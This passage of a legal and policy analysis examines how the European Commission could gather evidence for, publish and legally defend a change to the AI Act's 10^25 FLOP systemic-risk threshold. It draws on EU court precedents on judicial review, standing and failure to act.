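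The Commission can use both declared and public compute figures. It could compare them for every model that has both, and publish how far apart they usually are without naming any model. Suppose it did this for 20 models and found that the public estimate was within a factor of two of the declared figure for 18 of them. Outsiders would then know that public estimates are good enough to count models well above or below a proposed threshold, and roughly how many models near it are in doubt. If public estimates were consistently too low, researchers could correct for that.

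This comparison would also help expose bad declarations. If most companies' figures were close to the public estimates but one company's was only a fifth of its estimate, that company would need to explain the difference.

### What the Commission can cite in public

Article 78 requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Training compute probably qualifies for most closed models, because competitors could use it to work out a company's costs and methods. Article 339 of the TFEU adds a general duty of professional secrecy for EU officials. It mentions companies' "cost components", so it may also cover itemised compliance costs.

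The Commission can still publish totals, for example that it had received notifications for 70 models from 15 providers and that 40 of those models were below 10^26 FLOP. The count should be easy to check against the public list of systemic-risk models, though the list may leave out confidential details.

Aggregate figures can reveal a company's confidential data when they cover only a few models. If the Commission reported that the two largest models had used an average of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the company that had used 2 × 10^27 could work out that the other had used 4 × 10^27. If the Commission said it had set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, anyone could calculate the size of that run. Using the average of the five largest runs, or rounding heavily, would protect companies better but make the Commission's reasoning harder to check.

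Providers could also let the Commission publish their figures, and some might have little reason to refuse for models that are two or three years old. If they refuse, the Commission could cite public estimates and state that confidential data support them. That would be honest, but readers would have to trust the Commission on the most important step in its argument.

The rules for fining a provider offer a partial solution, because they let the company under investigation have named outside lawyers and technical experts read unredacted documents under strict terms. No such arrangement exists for a delegated act, which affects every provider and is open to comment from anyone. The nearest substitute is review by the scientific panel, whose rapporteur and contributors could examine the data and publish an opinion on whether the figures support the new threshold.

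Confidentiality rules also affect later reviews of the threshold, because Article 78 requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If the Commission collected compute figures only to check compliance, it could have to delete some of them before the next review. It could avoid this by naming threshold reviews as a purpose when it collects the data, or by keeping anonymised yearly totals.

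### The best supplier for each kind of evidence

Compliance costs are the hardest evidence to obtain because nobody has to report them. The Commission could check companies' cost figures against what outside evaluators charge for similar tests, although evaluators benefit from a rule that creates demand for their work.

| Evidence | Best supplier | Route | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model counts | Providers | Notifications under Article 52 | Most models below 10^25 FLOP are missing |
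| Compute figures | Providers, with public estimates as a check | Notifications, documentation and Article 91 requests | The Commission can publish few individual figures |
| Efficiency trends | Independent researchers | Published studies and paid experiments | Leading developers keep their methods secret |
| Capability results | The AI Office, with providers' own evaluations | Article 92 evaluations, documentation and ordinary access to public models | The Office has few staff and limited grounds for testing models below the threshold |
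| Compliance costs | Providers, with outside evaluators' prices as a check | Voluntary surveys or a request to the advisory forum | The Commission has no clear power to demand them, and companies have a reason to overstate them |

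## How much evidence would survive a challenge in court

The Commission may have to defend a new threshold before the EU courts. The General Court hears most challenges to the Commission's acts, and the Court of Justice decides appeals on points of law. If either court annulled the delegated act that set the new threshold, the threshold would return to 10^25 FLOP.

How much evidence the Commission needs depends on how closely judges would review its decision. On a lenient reading of the case law, the Commission has wide discretion over technical matters, so it only has to consult and give reasons. On a strict reading, it must also be able to show a careful and complete scientific record, and a court can annul the act over one important gap. The judgments mostly fit the lenient reading when the dispute is about how the Commission weighed its evidence, and the strict reading when the Commission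 overlooked something relevant.

### What judges check

The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises the current test for judicial review in its case-law digest for August and September 2025. When the Commission makes complex assessments under a delegated power, judges don't substitute their own. On the merits, they check for materially incorrect facts, a manifest error of assessment or a misuse of powers. To prove a manifest error, an applicant needs evidence that makes the Commission's factual assessment implausible, so an expert's preference for 5 × 10^25 FLOP over 10^26 wouldn't be enough.

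Judges check that the evidence behind the Commission's assessment is accurate, reliable and consistent, contains all the relevant information, and can support the conclusion. They also decide questions of law for themselves, so they would not defer to the Commission on what "state of the art" means in Article 51(3).

The duty to examine the facts carefully goes back to *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), a European Court of Justice case about import duty on an electron microscope. German customs demanded DM 31,110 in duty on the university's Japanese microscope. The university objected, and the Commission then decided that Philips made an equivalent microscope in the Community, which ruled out an exemption. The Court declared the Commission's decision invalid for three reasons. The Commission had always followed its expert group, but nothing showed that the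 group's members knew enough about chemistry, biology or geographical sciences, or had asked anyone who did. The university had no chance to put its case. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

The point about expertise matters most for the threshold. Member-state experts are not required to know how companies train AI models, so the Commission would be unwise to rely on consulting them alone. The right to be heard is less of a worry. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that the right to be heard in procedures against a specific person does not extend to general measures, so a provider could not overturn a new threshold just because the Commission had never invited its views.

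The Commission must also be able to produce the facts it relied on. In *Kingdom of Spain v Council of the European Union* (2006), the European Court of Justice reviewed a reform that kept 35% of the old cotton subsidy tied to growing cotton, so that the crop would stay profitable. The Commission's profitability study left out fixed labour costs, such as those of farmers and their families, and the institutions had not examined the effect on the ginning companies that process the cotton. The Court accepted that the Council had wide discretion, but annulled the scheme because the Council could not show that it had considered all the relevant factors. Spain did not have to prove that 35% was too low, because the institutions had given the judges too little information to check whether it was enough.

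A threshold of 10^26 FLOP could be challenged in the same way, since it is also a single number meant to achieve a stated aim. If the figures behind it were confidential, the Commission could still submit them to the General Court, which has procedures for deciding how much the other side may see. But the Commission would need to have the figures when it adopted the act. Under the *Alpharma* ruling, judges assess an act on the information that was, or should have been, available at that time, so a study commissioned after the lawsuit began would come too late.

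The duty to give reasons under Article 296 TFEU is easier to meet. The Court held in the cotton case that an institution adopting a general measure can limit its reasons to the situation that led to the measure and the objectives it pursues, and doesn't have to justify every technical choice. A few recitals about the growth of training compute would probably satisfy this duty, but they would not make up for missing evidence. The Court annulled the cotton reform even though the reasons given for it were adequate.

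### When the Commission can depart from expert advice

The leading cases on expert advice come from a 1998 ban on several antibiotics in animal feed. *Precautionary principle new developments in the case law* identifies Pfizer as the only producer of one of them, virginiamycin. Pfizer challenged the ban and lost on every claim, according to InforMEA's *Pfizer Animal Health SA v. Council of the European Union* (2002).

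The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had not considered virginiamycin an immediate risk. The court held that the institutions could disagree with the committee, but had to give reasons of a comparable scientific level. In Alpharma's case, which concerned another antibiotic, the institutions had acted without the committee's opinion. The court held that they could do this only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity, though it found their evidence sufficient.

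Someone challenging the threshold could argue that the Commission should likewise have asked the AI Act's scientific panel. The analogy is imperfect, because the antibiotics rulings concerned preventive health measures that took away a company's authorisation. The General Court was also less strict in two more recent cases, decided in 2025, about the EU's green taxonomy, a classification of sustainable investments. It held that an expert group's recommendations did not bind the Commission, and that an advisory platform's general comments were sufficient consultation even though they did not cover every technical criterion.

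The Commission could therefore amend the presumption even if the panel's opinion were incomplete or unfavourable. But if the panel advised keeping 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would need a scientific answer to the panel's arguments.

### Titanium dioxide

In 2019 the Commission adopted a delegated regulation classifying some powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected carcinogens when inhaled. It followed a more thorough procedure than the AI Act requires for amending the threshold. A French agency submitted a scientific dossier, interested parties commented on it, and the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee adopted an opinion by consensus. The Commission then consulted the public for four weeks, according to the EU General Court's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022).

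The committee had given decisive weight to one study of lung tumours. Manufacturers and users of the pigment argued that the lungs in that study might have been so full of dust that the result was meaningless. To check this, the committee had estimated the volume of the dust from the density of individual particles. But the particles tend to clump together, and a clump takes up more space than its particles would separately. If clumps were half as dense, for example, the same weight of dust would fill twice the volume.

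The General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide in 2022, finding that the Commission had made a manifest error in assessing the study's reliability. France and the Commission appealed. Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification* reports that Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, recommended overturning the annulment.

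According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the density value was appropriate, which was a scientific question. But the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account, having never examined whether clumping affected the result.

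The distinction is not sharp, because judges must decide that clumping matters before they can fault an expert for ignoring it. Still, it gives the Commission a workable rule. Relying heavily on one study was not itself an error, so the Commission could make the JRC compute study its main evidence for 10^26 FLOP. The Commission would then have to account for what the study leaves out, such as tests of the models that a higher threshold would release from the presumption.

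### Vacuum cleaners

The Commission's 2013 delegated regulation on energy labels for vacuum cleaners failed for a different reason. It required energy performance to be measured with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, objected that the directive behind the labels required information about energy consumption "during use", when the container has dust in it.

The Commission defended testing with an empty container by arguing that studies by Cenelec, a European standards body, all showed that only such tests gave comparable results in different laboratories. Dyson lost at first because it had not shown that more reliable tests existed, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (2015).

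On appeal, the Court of Justice held that the General Court should have addressed Dyson's complaint that the Commission had exceeded its power, rather than how much discretion the Commission had within that power. The case returned to the General Court, and Dyson won (*Dyson v Commission*, 2018). The court held that the directive required tests as close as possible to real use, with some dust in the container, and that the Commission had disregarded this essential element. It did not consider whether a scientifically valid test of that kind existed. It wrote that if none did, the Commission could have proposed a change to the directive.

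The label relied on a measurement that the law did not allow, so better evidence would not have saved it. The Commission would run the same risk if it set the AI threshold according to how many models the AI Office's staff can supervise. Even with an excellent study of that workload, it could lose, because Article 51(3) requires a threshold that reflects the state of the art.

An applicant could also compare training compute itself to the empty container, since compute doesn't measure capability directly. That argument is much weaker, because Parliament and the Council chose compute themselves in Article 51(2).

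### Nuclear power and gas

Austria's challenge to the green taxonomy is the best precedent for the Commission. In March 2022 the Commission added some nuclear and gas activities to the taxonomy by delegated regulation. Austria asked the General Court to annul the regulation that October (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 7 October 2022 — Austria v Commission*, 2023). The court dismissed the case in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas*, 2025).

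The Commission had relied largely on work done for an earlier delegated regulation, including further studies of nuclear energy that its technical expert group had recommended. Austria argued that the new act needed its own impact assessment and public consultation. The court disagreed because the two acts belonged together and the earlier work already covered the subject.

Austria also argued that including nuclear power was too controversial for a delegated act. The court replied that Article 290 TFEU reserves the essential elements of a law for the legislators, and that political controversy doesn't make an element essential. It added that delegating technical criteria lets the Commission adapt them as technology develops. This reasoning would help the Commission defend a new compute threshold, which Article 51(3) of the AI Act expressly allows it to set.

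Austria's scientific objections concerned reactor accidents, radioactive waste and other risks. The court found that Austria had not shown a manifest error, and that the Commission did not have to rule out every reasonable doubt, since that would require zero risk. By the same logic, the Commission wouldn't have to prove that every model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is harmless.

The court even accepted a threshold that the Commission had loosened for practical reasons. Gas-fired power plants without carbon capture cannot meet the taxonomy's usual limit of 100 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, so the Commission set a higher limit for them and attached other conditions. The Commission could similarly defend a higher compute threshold by explaining how it would designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

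This precedent has two limits. The Commission has no official impact assessment of the 10^25 FLOP threshold to reuse. And Austria has appealed, according to Vindobona's *Taxonomy* (2025), so the Court of Justice may revise the reasoning.

In the companion case on wind power, campaigners complained that the Commission had ignored emissions from the power plants that run when the wind drops. The Commission had considered these emissions and explained why it could not quantify them, and the court found no manifest error. The Commission could treat algorithmic efficiency the same way, because the estimates range too widely to produce a threshold. If it set out the estimates and explained why it gave them little weight, its decision would probably survive a challenge on this point. In the cotton and titanium dioxide cases, by contrast, the institutions or their experts had left out relevant factors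 altogether.

### Who could sue

Under Article 263 TFEU, any member state, the Parliament or the Council can challenge a delegated act without showing that it affects them. A single government can therefore sue even if it failed to persuade enough others to block the act in the Council. The deadline is two months from publication, plus short extensions.

Companies have to meet a stricter test. They can challenge a general act of this kind only if it directly concerns them and either needs no implementing measures or also concerns them individually. The EU courts have heard such challenges from makers and users of titanium dioxide and from Dyson.

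If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, the provider of a 4 × 10^24 FLOP model would have a good argument for standing, because it would immediately have to notify the Commission and take on new duties. The Commission might reply that its later decisions about the model are implementing measures. The provider could then challenge such a decision, or a fine, and argue under Article 277 TFEU that the threshold it was based on was unlawful.

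Private parties would find it much harder to challenge an increase in the threshold. Providers that escaped the duties would have no reason to sue. A provider that was still covered might object to its competitors' relief, but its own duties would not change. Civil-society groups would almost certainly lack standing, because the groups in the other taxonomy cases used a special review procedure for environmental law that is unlikely to cover the AI Act. A challenge would therefore realistically come from governments or the Parliament.

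### Whether the Commission could lose by doing nothing

Under Article 265 TFEU, a court can instead declare that an institution has unlawfully failed to act. The applicant must first call on the institution to act and give it two months to respond. Companies and campaign groups have only a narrow right to bring such cases, so this route is also mainly for governments and the other EU institutions.

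Sweden used it successfully over endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. The EU's law on biocides required the Commission to adopt, by 13 December 2013, delegated acts with criteria for identifying them. The Commission missed the deadline and said it was still preparing an impact assessment. According to Tawil (2015), in *Endocrine Disrupters (ED)*, Sweden sued in July 2014 with support from Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Finland, among others.

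The General Court held that the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to act (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015) and that the unfinished impact assessment did not excuse the delay. The court also found criticism of the Commission's draft criteria irrelevant to whether it had to act, according to the judgment as quoted in Food Packaging Forum's *EDCs Sweden wins court case against European Commission*.

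Article 51(3) of the AI Act also uses "shall adopt", but only "when necessary" and without a deadline. The duty is therefore conditional, and a government would first have to prove that 10^25 FLOP had become so outdated that the Commission could not reasonably think otherwise. That is difficult while informed people disagree about whether the threshold should go up, go down or stay the same. The government wouldn't need to prove what the new number should be.

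The Commission could also reply that it had reviewed the evidence and found no change necessary. That reply would normally end a failure-to-act case, because the Commission would have taken a position. The government would have to challenge the refusal instead, and judges would probably give the Commission wide discretion.

The Commission's position would be weaker if it had already accepted that a change was necessary. If, for example, it published a draft in February 2027 stating that 10^25 FLOP no longer reflected the state of the art, then took no further action for two years, it would have acknowledged that the condition in Article 51(3) was met. The duty would then look much more like the one in the biocides law, and an unfinished impact assessment would be a poor excuse for the delay. Public remarks that the threshold covers too many models, such as those by the Commission's spokesperson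 in 2025, are weaker evidence because they are not formal findings.

Even a successful case may bring slow results. The Commission adopted the criteria for endocrine disruptors in September 2017, nearly two years after it lost in court.

### A threshold of 10^26 FLOP based only on model counts

Suppose the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in May 2027. Its only justification is that about 77 models worldwide had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, compared with a handful when negotiators agreed on that threshold, and only about 24 had exceeded 10^26. The figures of 77 and 24 are Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. The Commission consults the member states' experts, and neither Parliament nor the Council objects, but one government that wants stricter rules sues.

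A government's challenge would probably fail on the duty to give reasons, because the Commission has described the situation and its aim, and anyone can follow the argument. The government would also struggle to show that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP was a manifest error, because the JRC study recommends the same figure. Judges wouldn't choose between 10^26 and 5 × 10^25 themselves.

The government could next argue that the Commission had exceeded its power, as in Dyson's case. Article 51(3) concerns technological change, while model counts have grown largely because companies spend more. The Commission would answer that a threshold so many models exceed no longer identifies the most advanced ones. That answer is reasonable if the act explains how the number of models bears on identifying the frontier. If the act cites only an excessive number of models, it would look like a measure to reduce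 the AI Office's workload. Judges would decide this point without deferring to the Commission, and the outcome is hard to predict.

The count is also open to attack. It is a forecast, it includes models nobody offers in the EU, and it doesn't follow the Commission's own rules for calculating compute. Providers have had to notify the Commission of their models since August 2025, so the government could ask why the Commission used a public forecast when it had better data in its files. The Commission could avoid this problem by using the notifications.

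The biggest problem is what the Commission left out, and more accurate counts would not solve it. The record omits algorithmic improvements, which Article 51(3) names as a reason to change the threshold and which can point towards a lower one. It also has no evidence on what models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can do, or on whether designation could catch the dangerous ones. The government could compare these gaps to the missing labour costs in the cotton case, and it would probably win.

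The missing impact assessment would further weaken the Commission's case, though it might not be decisive alone. The AI Act doesn't require one, but under *Alpharma*, judges can check whether an institution has followed its published guidelines for using its discretion, so the government could try to rely on the Better Regulation rules. The Commission would also have had to consider several of the missing factors in an assessment.

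The Commission could repair most of this without settling the scientific disputes. Together with the notified model counts, its file would need:

- an account of the main estimates of algorithmic progress, with reasons for the weight it gave them
- comparable test results for a sample of models across the range from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP
- an explanation of why it preferred 10^26 to keeping 10^25 or choosing a number in between
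- a plan for finding and designating dangerous models below the new threshold
- an answer to any contrary advice from the scientific panel

The test results would take the most work. If they showed some models in the range were close to the frontier, the Commission could still choose 10^26, but it would have to explain how it would deal with those models.

### What would happen after an annulment

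A lawsuit does not suspend a delegated act unless judges order it, and judgments take years. Austria waited almost three years for a first ruling, and Dyson won only after five years and an appeal. If a government challenged the new threshold in autumn 2027, it might get a judgment between 2030 and 2032. The Commission will probably have revised the threshold again by then, so the ruling might matter mainly for the next one.

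An annulment normally applies retroactively. The 10^25 FLOP threshold would count as having applied all along, so providers that had in good faith stopped assessing systemic risks would have been in breach. The court could prevent this by temporarily keeping the annulled act's effects in place. It did so in the cotton case, where farmers had already adapted to the new scheme, and gave the institutions a reasonable period to adopt a replacement.
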